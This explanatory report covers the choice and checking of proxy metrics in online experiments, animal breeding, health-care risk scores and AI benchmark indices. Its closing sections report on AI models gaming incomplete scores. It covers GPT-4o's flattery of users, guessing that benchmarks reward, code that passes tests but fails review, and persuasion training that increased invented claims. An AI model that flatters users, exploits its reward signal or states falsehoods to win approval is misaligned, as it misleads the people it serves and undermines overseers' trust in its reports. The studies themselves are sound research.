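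*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the remedy with 1,500 simulated tests. The true effects on the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise in their measurements has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects should therefore have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 0.53, which makes a poor proxy look better than it is.

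Nobody can observe the true effects, but a company can estimate the noise from how much individual users vary within each test. Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a model in which every measured effect is a true effect plus noise of that size, and it recovers the weaker relationship. The problem also occurs in real tests. In their collection of 307, the noise in many candidate proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome.

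Netflix uses a simpler version. In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) calculate the covariance of the measured effects and subtract the covariance that noise alone would produce. To see how much the noise matters, they took 96 comparisons from real tests and discarded users at random. With one million users per test, the line relating the long-term metric to the short-term one was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. The product changes were the same, so the extra steepness came from noise. Subtracting the noise covariance typically removed about 63% of the error in the covariance.

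The subtraction assumes that the noise has the same pattern in every test. For cases where it doesn't, Bibaut and colleagues offer a slower method that compares each user with the average of the other users in the same test, so that no user's noise enters both sides of the comparison. As with genetic correlations, the observed relationship can even have the wrong sign. People who click a lot tend to be loyal subscribers, but a change that raises clicks with misleading headlines may drive subscribers away.

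### Should a proxy be sensitive or accurate?

Even after an analyst removes the noise from past tests, the next test will have noise of its own. A proxy that follows the outcome closely is of little use if a normal test cannot detect a change in it. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore rate a proxy by the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ signal variance)

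Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, and the signal variance is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from test to test.

The best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose early renewals have an r of 0.9 but a noise variance eight times the signal variance. Their quality is 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.30. Clicks have an r of only 0.5, but their noise variance is a quarter of the signal variance, so their quality is 0.45. In a test with 100 times as many users, the noise variance is 100 times smaller, and quality rises to 0.87 for renewals and 0.50 for clicks.

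Tripuraneni and colleagues look for the best weighted sum of several proxies, which is the same problem Hazel solved for animal breeders, except that they do not allow negative weights. On held-out tests, their index had a quality of 0.302, a modest improvement over the 0.279 of an index built by an older method.

Some of the same researchers developed that older method. Its current version, in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025), treats sensitivity and accuracy as separate goals. Sensitivity is the share of past tests in which a metric showed a statistically significant effect. Accuracy is the correlation between a metric's measured effect and the later effect on the number of daily users. Across 70 metrics and more than 300 tests of a recommendation system, the more sensitive metrics tended to be less accurate. The short-term number of daily users was the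 most accurate metric and the least sensitive.

Their method searches for weighted sums that cannot gain sensitivity without losing accuracy, or the reverse, and people choose among them. They tried the chosen proxy on more than 500 tests from the following six months. The proxy showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term number of daily users. When the later effect on daily users was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term figure. The proxy never showed a significant effect in the wrong direction in these tests, though they have seen this in under 1% of tests elsewhere.

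This is better evidence than a fit to old tests because it uses new ones. But the "long-term" outcome used to build the proxy was the average over the last week of a 30-day test, so the proxy could miss harm that takes longer to appear. The proxy and the outcome were also measured on the same users, and Zito and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared by the two is hard to tell apart from a real relationship.

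A company that measures both the proxy and the outcome can combine them. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) gives each a weight that depends on the size of the test. A north star is the industry's name for the outcome a company ultimately wants. The formula closely resembles Hazel's, but it penalises noise more heavily if the company demands stronger evidence before launching a change.

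Chou tried this on 15 Netflix tests with 50 new versions among them. The proxy was clicks and the outcome was plays. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. The best weights were:

| Users per group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (typical) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

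In Chou's simulations of changes with no effect on the outcome, a rule based only on the proxy approved more of these useless changes for launch as the tests grew. Large tests detect slight rises in clicks that small tests miss, so more of the changes pass. In an enormous test, about half would pass, because about half raise clicks by some amount.

At Netflix, plays were so noisy that clicks alone had a higher expected return than plays alone at every test size in the data. Ignoring a useful proxy can therefore give a lower expected return than relying on it. These returns were calculated from estimated correlations, not observed, and 15 tests is a small sample for estimating those correlations.

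### Traits that nobody recorded

Every method described so far needs records of the outcome. If a trait matters but nobody recorded it, a retrospective test cannot show that an index harms it. A well-known study of American health care found a serious omission of this kind, but only because the same patients' records contained the missing information.

Health systems in the United States run care programmes for patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so some systems use a commercial risk score to decide whom to enrol. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such score, which predicted how much a patient's care would cost as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

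*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, which reanalyses the case, notes that the score predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. It would therefore have passed a retrospective test that compared predicted costs with actual costs. But Black patients were less likely to get a place than equally ill white patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes this to unequal access to care. White patients are more likely to seek treatment, so they have higher bills than equally sick patients from racial minorities.

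Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because their data included each patient's active chronic conditions and avoidable costs (spending that better care might have prevented) as well as bills. They could therefore compare different prediction targets for the same patients, and found that a more direct measure of need was both fairer and more accurate. The study estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those the score would automatically select from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites.

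*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed illness. The records therefore probably still understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

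If the hospital had kept only billing records, the same researchers using the same methods would have found nothing wrong. Testers can avoid this problem by listing what matters before they start and collecting any missing data. They don't have to measure everyone. The 2025 reanalysis compared the possible labels using a balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A hospital without a direct measure of health might learn a lot from a sample of that size.

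### Effects that bypass the proxy

Even complete records can mislead if a choice affects the outcome other than through the proxy. The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die if they had frequent irregular heartbeats. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths.

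CAST enrolled heart-attack survivors whose irregular heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo.

The proxy had improved in all of these patients, so measurement noise does not explain the result. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but also harmed patients in some other way. A study of past patients could easily have missed the harm. If less damaged hearts respond better to treatment, patients whose irregular beats stopped would outlive the others even if the drugs were killing some of them. And if doctors mostly treated their sickest patients, any extra deaths could have been blamed on the illness.

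Bibaut and colleagues include such effects in one of their models:

effect on outcome = b × effect on proxy + direct effect

The direct effect is the part of a change's effect that bypasses the proxy. Their subtraction method still estimates b correctly if the direct effects in past tests were unrelated to the effects on the proxy, but b then predicts only the part of the next change's effect that passes through the proxy. Their most precise alternative method assumes there are no direct effects and can be far off when there are some. They suggest that a gap between the two methods' results could be a warning sign, but leave developing such a test to future research.

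In a milder case, Facebook removed some quality measures, including penalties for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse when it ranked sensational videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above the comparison group's.

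Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues cite a study of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Most of the workshop's participants thought that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. However, two months is too short to reveal a result like Facebook's. Companies also usually stop a test early if the change does obvious harm, so they know less about how well proxies predict bad outcomes.

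The remedy is a randomised test that runs long enough to measure the outcome itself. Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute. The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment that varied the number of advertisements people heard. When researchers used several standard methods to estimate the long-term effects from ordinary user data instead, the estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. A company cannot run every test for two years, but Sigerson and colleagues' participants agreed that even a few long tests are valuable for checking a proxy.

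### Going beyond past choices

A retrospective test covers only what people have already tried. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, a company whose records ended when the target peaked would find that the proxy and target agreed perfectly, and would have no reason to expect the target's later decline.

Using a proxy can also change how people try to raise it. One of Sigerson and colleagues' participants imagined a company finding that users active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but there is no reason for activity on day 60 to rise as much. The participants generally thought a proxy works only for changes similar to those tested when it was built, so a proxy built from tests of notifications may badly mispredict the effects of changes to a ranking algorithm.

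Selective breeding may also change the correlations between traits. The correlation between protein yield and conception has been stable in Israel, but this is only partly reassuring. Israel began genomic selection in 2015 and the data end with cows born in 2016, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the correlation will hold under faster selection.

Predicting a cow's later performance from her first lactation is another kind of extrapolation. In Israeli data, Weller and colleagues found that the genetic correlations between protein yields in different lactations were all below 0.65, while those for conception status were above 0.89. The US comparison used first lactations, so, judging by these correlations, it is a better guide to a cow's later fertility than to her later yield.

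A different rule would also have led to different choices, which can affect later results. Chou and colleagues add up the gains from past tests as if each launch had no effect on the others. If two changes solve the same problem, launching the first makes the second worth less, and the total is too high. They consider the assumption reasonable at Netflix, where most changes are small and affect different parts of the product. It is less reasonable for a herd, because each generation is bred from the one before.

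The best protection is to keep checking the new index after adopting it. Zito and colleagues recommend a holdback, which is a group of users who receive none of the changes launched because of the proxy. Comparing them with everyone else shows whether the launches together improved the outcome. The Minnesota herd's unselected line served the same purpose for dairy cows. The company in Zito and colleagues' study also recalculates its proxy's weights every five or six months.

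### A checklist for retrospective tests

- **Separate data:** Choose the winners with one set of users, patients or animals, and measure the results in another.
- **Shared luck:** Shuffle the groups at random. If the proxy and the outcome still appear related, subtract that relationship from the real one.
- **Number of attempts:** Count every index or rule that anyone tried, and confirm the best one on later data.
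- **Test size:** Give the outcome more weight as tests get larger.
- **Missing records:** List the traits that matter and measure any unrecorded ones in at least a small sample.
- **Other routes:** Ask how the choice could do harm without changing the proxy, and run some randomised tests long enough to find out.
- **New territory:** Check whether the new index would push harder than past choices did, or in a different way. If so, introduce it gradually and keep a comparison group on the old one.

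## What do AI benchmark suites leave out, and which models do they favour as a result?

Publishers of AI composite scores usually disclose what goes into them, so anyone can look up what a score omits. It is harder to tell whether an omission matters to a buyer. As with the bulls' fertility, that depends on how the omitted trait varies with the score among the models on sale.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

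Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely quoted composites. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the components of version 5.0.1:

| Category | Component | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business projects that meet set criteria and that AI judges prefer for analysis and presentation |
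| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Completing office workflows without breaking a guardrail |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers about long documents that meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real software projects that pass tests and a quality rubric |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Command-line tasks that pass every test |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Research tasks that pass every test |
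| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Correct answers to hard physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | Correct answers to factual questions |
| General | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | Avoiding wrong answers when the model lacks the right one |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Correct answers to expert-level questions |

The index mostly tests English text. Artificial Analysis measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, so these have little or no weight in the index. No component tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests or tells users what they want to hear.

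Cost and speed have no weight either, although Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the average cost and time per task beside the score. Leaving them out favours models that use a lot of computing to get a few more answers right. For example, the first version of the FrontierCode benchmark reported each model at its best-performing level of effort. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 13.4% of the 50 hardest tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 6.3%, but GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens, the units of text that developers charge for (The Context, *FrontierCode*, 2026).

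An overall score can also hide large differences between categories. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka) lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

The index stops measuring some traits because the best models have mastered them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because it no longer separated the top models. The change makes the index better at ranking those models, but a later model could do worse on such questions without losing points.

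### An index with fitted weights

Epoch AI, a research institute, takes a different approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. Software estimates all of these together from published scores, many of which are missing. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) contrasts this method with the prescribed weights of Artificial Analysis.

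Such a fit weights some scores more than others, even though nobody sets the weights. Suppose two benchmarks have equally steep curves, and a model scores 50% on one and 98% on the other. In a least-squares fit, an extra percentage point on the first raises the model's estimated capability about 13 times as much as an extra point on the second, because the curve is nearly flat close to 100%. The same benchmark can therefore affect one model's estimate much more than another's.

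The fit gives a benchmark influence according to how well it tracks whatever the other benchmarks have in common. Unlike Hazel's formula, it doesn't include how much anyone values each trait. If a test of honesty were unrelated to the rest, its fitted curve would be almost flat, so it would barely affect the ranking even if the buyer cared most about honesty. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, can give such a trait 5% of the total because somebody thinks it deserves that much.

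A fitted index also depends on which abilities people choose to test. Epoch's collection covers mathematics, coding, general knowledge and computer use, among other things, but few if any of its benchmarks test safety. If many benchmarks test the same ability, that ability will count for more in the estimate. Lin and Lin tested this by adding copies of existing benchmarks to a similar fit of 354 model configurations. Configurations moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking when every benchmark had equal weight, and 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight. Both shifts are small for a list of 354, so duplication alone will rarely change which models are near the top.

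### Wrong answers and guesses

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this favours models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Guessing earns p points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing pays even if p is 1%. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average from guessing becomes:

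p − k × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, so that a model can answer or abstain accordingly.

Two hypothetical models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A guesses the other 40 and gets a quarter of them right, while model B answers "I don't know" to all 40.

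| Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70 | 60 |
| 1 point | 40 | 60 |
| 3 points | −20 | 60 |

Model A ranks first only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a third of a point. Most buyers who care about wrong answers would therefore choose the wrong model if they relied on a test without a penalty.

Alongside the paper, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model was slightly more accurate but made almost three times as many errors. OpenAI chose this pair to illustrate the paper's argument, so it does not show that more accurate models usually make more errors. A model that can answer more questions without guessing has fewer left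 to get wrong, so higher accuracy should often come with fewer errors.

Artificial Analysis has since added the missing trait to its index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of recalling facts without guessing. The current version gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including those in which the model declined to answer.

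If a model answers half of the 3,000 questions correctly and declines the rest, one more right answer would add 1/300 of a point to its index score, and one wrong answer would subtract about the same amount. Guessing would therefore raise its expected score only when its confidence is above roughly 50%. For a model that answers 80% correctly, a wrong answer would subtract two and a half times as much, because there are fewer non-correct responses to divide by, so the threshold rises to about 71%. These thresholds follow from the way the two components combine, and nobody seems to have chosen them deliberately.

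Other parts of the index still favour guessing. Models give a confidence score with each HLE-Diamond answer, but only correct answers count towards the index.

No single penalty for wrong answers is right for every use. A wrong answer does little harm if the user can check it in seconds, such as by running a suggested line of code. It can do much more if a nurse is asking about a dose. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, rather than only a combined score, lets each buyer apply their own penalty.

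### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks usually run a model's code against automated tests, which check what the code does but not whether anybody could maintain it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has twice reviewed what the tests miss.

The first, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code. The table shows how many submissions had each kind of problem.

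| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Code that passed the tests had about as many problems as code that failed, apart from problems with the core function, which the tests are meant to check. This suggests that the omitted traits were nearly unrelated to the score, but only four submissions passed, so a single submission changes a figure by 25 points. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, and both projects have unusually high standards. The reviewers estimated that the passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task. Code that was not ready to merge could therefore still have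 saved time.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a stronger study. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming issues. They reviewed 296 submissions from five AI models for 95 of these issues, without being told whether a person or an AI had written the code.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers.

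That gap concerns how good the models are in absolute terms. A buyer comparing models needs to know whether the tests ranked them correctly, and for large differences they mostly did. By the tests' measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 30 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63, and maintainers also accepted more of the newer models' code. Higher-scoring models were therefore better on the omitted trait, though perhaps by less than their scores implied. METR estimates that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. This estimate is fragile, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points when only the best models of their time are included, and it reverses for one of the three projects.

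For models with similar scores, the tests were a poor guide to code quality. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 issues, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was also in quality.

These results may understate what the models can do in practice. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the code after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and a user in a LessWrong discussion, *Are LLMs not getting better*, objects that the study misses a noticeable jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. That is only the user's impression, but later measurements also suggest an improvement.

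The software company Cognition built FrontierCode with open-source maintainers. It grades code with hidden tests and a rubric that covers style, project conventions and whether a change breaks anything else, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The best score on its 100 hardest tasks was 34.3% in June 2026, according to The Context. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% in October. Cognition revised the benchmark in between, which may account for part of the rise, but code quality seems to be improving along with general ability.

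Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the benchmark wrongly passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, an older test, though this is a company's claim about its own product. Artificial Analysis now gives FrontierCode 15% of its index, so the index no longer leaves out code quality. But an AI model applies the rubric, so the index rewards code that this model judges to be good.

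Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests require a function with a particular name, although a correct solution doesn't need a function with that name. METR found this kind of error in only one of the 27 issues it checked. The error favours a model that happens to use the expected name or was trained on the original solution.

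### Safety properties

Suites that measure general ability contain very little testing of safety properties, such as refusing to help with an attack or behaving honestly under pressure. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used a language model to classify the questions in several well-known benchmarks and found that under 0.30% of MixEval, a popular general test, concerned values or alignment.

AutomationBench-AA is the closest thing to a safety test in the Artificial Analysis index. It gives a model tasks in simulated business software and checks that certain things, which might include an unrelated customer's record, stay unchanged. A model that breaks any of these guardrails scores zero for that task, however much of the work it finished.

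This rule is strict, but it applies to only 5% of the index. A model that completed every objective but broke a guardrail in one task out of five would lose one index point. Artificial Analysis reported a six-point spread among six leading models on version 4.3 of the index, so a model that breaks guardrails could easily make up the lost point in other parts of the index. The guardrails also cover only accidental damage during office work, so they do not test how a model responds when a user asks for something harmful.

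Whether this omission favours less safe models depends on which property is left out. The best-known study, *Safetywashing* by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), gave each of a large set of language models a general capability score, based on the main pattern in the models' results on standard benchmarks. It then checked how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed that score.

Some properties closely followed capability. More capable models did better on tests of moral judgement and on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. Other properties had a weak or unfavourable relationship with capability, including resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. More capable models also contained more information that could help someone build a weapon, so they were clearly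 worse on that measure.

Ren and colleagues were mainly worried about the first group. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever capability does, a developer can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. A buyer's index can most easily leave out these benchmarks, because a capable model will already score well on them. It still needs separate tests for the properties that are only weakly related to capability.

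A high correlation between benchmark scores and capability can also mislead about the property the benchmark is meant to measure. A model may do well on TruthfulQA because it has learned the facts, yet still deceive users when there is a reason to. More capable models would then score higher without necessarily being more honest.

These correlations come from models that date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed both their training methods and their safeguards. A correlation found in one generation of models may not hold in the next, because a developer can train directly for a safety property in a way that a cattle breeder cannot. The study is still evidence that safety properties differ in how they relate to capability, but buyers should not rely on its individual figures.

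### Is a narrow suite good enough?

A benchmark doesn't have to measure everything. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not suit every use, and buyers can also look at prices, safety reports and trials on their own work. Combining every trait into one score would require weights that few buyers agree on, since a hospital and a games studio, for example, have good reasons to value a model's caution differently.

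Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* partly addresses this with separate indexes for different professions. The weights reflect how often each ability appears in the profession's work. In the finance and accounting index, for example, AA-Briefcase counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. Frequency is still an imperfect measure of importance, because a rare mistake in a tax return can cost more than many routine ones.

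There is also good evidence that a few benchmarks can stand in for many. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) analysed the scores of 118 models on 114 benchmarks and found that eight underlying patterns explained 90% of the variation. Lin and Lin ranked models with ten benchmarks from an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, then compared the ranking with results on benchmarks they had set aside. The average rank correlation was 0.80, and using every available benchmark raised it only to 0.84.

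Like any retrospective test, though, this evidence covers only traits that somebody has measured. Smola's recommended method picks benchmarks that predict many others. This is a sensible way to save money on tests, but it tends to leave out benchmarks that are unrelated to the rest. Buyers cannot infer the traits those benchmarks measure from the other scores, so those traits most need their own tests.

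The correlations may also be weaker among the models that buyers consider. Large collections of scores include many poor models that do badly at everything, which makes the benchmarks look closely related. A buyer usually compares a few strong models, which differ much less in general ability. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* illustrates how much an overall score can hide when models are similar. Among 15 freely downloadable models, it examined pairs whose overall accuracy differed by at most five percentage points. The typical pair was 1.2 points apart overall, but 4.7 points apart on the average subject. Across all the pairs, 29.5% changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports.

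A narrow suite is therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, as long as the buyer then checks the traits it omits. Cost and speed are easy to check, since anyone can look them up or measure them in an afternoon. Code quality is harder to check, and took METR's maintainers hundreds of reviews to assess. Rare but serious failures are also hard to check, because a short trial is unlikely to reveal them. The approach fails if a company's software automatically sends each job to the model with the highest score, because then nobody consults the other evidence.

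## What happens when an AI model is trained on an incomplete score?

Training can produce behaviour that no earlier model showed. Correlations measured on past models, or on the same model's past answers, are therefore less reliable for predicting how training will affect the traits the score omits.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, describes the usual training method, called reinforcement learning. It works roughly like this:

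1. The model receives a prompt and writes several answers.
2. Reward signals rate each answer. They can cover whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
3. Software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to give the highly rated answers and less likely to give the others.
4. The adjusted model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The reward signals and their weights form an index. Each round of training starts from the model as adjusted in the previous round, so a small preference in that index can compound.

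### How a rare answer becomes the usual one

Suppose people ask a model to comment on their business plans, and it gives three kinds of answer. The score is the share of users who click thumbs-up, which is 50% for a candid answer, 60% for a tactful one and 90% for a gushing one. Their real value to the user, out of ten, is 5, 7 and 1 respectively. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its score, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. All the numbers are invented.

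| Round | Candid | Tactful | Gushing | Thumbs-up | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 53% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 50.9% | 1.3% | 56% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 24.1% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 61% | 5.8 |
| 15 | 5.8% | 38.2% | 56.0% | 76% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 8.2% | 91.3% | 87% | 1.5 |

At the start, the score looks excellent. Its correlation with value across the model's answers is 0.92, because nearly all of them are candid or tactful, and the tactful ones have both higher scores and higher value. An analyst who read 1,000 of these answers would find, on average, only one that gushes.

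Now suppose the developer has the model write ten answers to each question and shows the user the highest-scoring one, without training the model on the score. This is selection, which can make an answer at most ten times as common as it was. Gushing answers appear about 1% of the time, and the average value is 6.9, higher than at any stage of training in the table.

The arithmetic resembles the breeder's correlated response. In each round, the average of any trait changes by:

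change = covariance of the trait with the score ÷ average score

The covariance between score and value depends on the answers the model currently gives, so it can change as training changes those answers. In this example, it is positive at the start and negative by round 10.

In real training, adjusting a model to favour one answer also affects its answers to other prompts, including kinds of prompt it was never trained on.

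### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

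Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and feedback has a weight of w, the flattering answer wins when 0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w, which means w > 0.5. If w starts at 0, two changes that each add 0.3 would seem harmless when tested separately, but together they would reverse the ranking.

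OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch the update despite these impressions.

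None of the release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, also discourages sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but had not made this research part of the release process.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

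Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, it had promised to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. Both accounts came too early to show how well these commitments worked.

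The accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI measured and missed, but weaker evidence of the cause, because neither reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The first cites too much attention to short-term feedback as the cause, and the second cites a combination of changes. How much the thumbs-up signal contributed is therefore unknown.

### Omission or a fault in the scorer?

Flattery could have raised the score in two ways. Users may have enjoyed the flattering answers and rated them accurately. The clicks would then have measured enjoyment correctly, and the flattery would be a side effect of leaving out honesty and the user's longer-term interests. Or users may have meant to rate how helpful an answer was but been misled by flattery, in which case the model would have been exploiting a flaw in the scorer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in this second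 way, as tailoring answers to quirks in the people who judge them.

Measuring the rewarded trait again with a better method can often show whether training exploited the scorer or the score left something out. If the improvement disappears, training exploited the scorer. If the improvement is real but something else got worse, omission is the more likely cause. For GPT-4o, this would mean showing users the facts they lacked and asking them to rate the same answers again. OpenAI's accounts contain no such test, so they don't show which problem occurred, and both may have.

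Inspecting individual cases can still miss many exploits. Belenky and colleagues cite figures in which AI judges, limited to wrongly flagging at most 5% of honest runs, caught 62% of exploits when they could read the model's reasoning but only 44% when they could not.

### Training models to persuade

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to honesty when a score rewards only persuasion. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. The models wrote pairs of messages, and an audience of 20 people, simulated by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

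The audience saw the messages but not the product description or news story behind them, so it had little chance to notice an invented detail. A third AI model checked each message against its source. The table shows results for the second version of the training, on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories per task.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | False claims before | False claims after |
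|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

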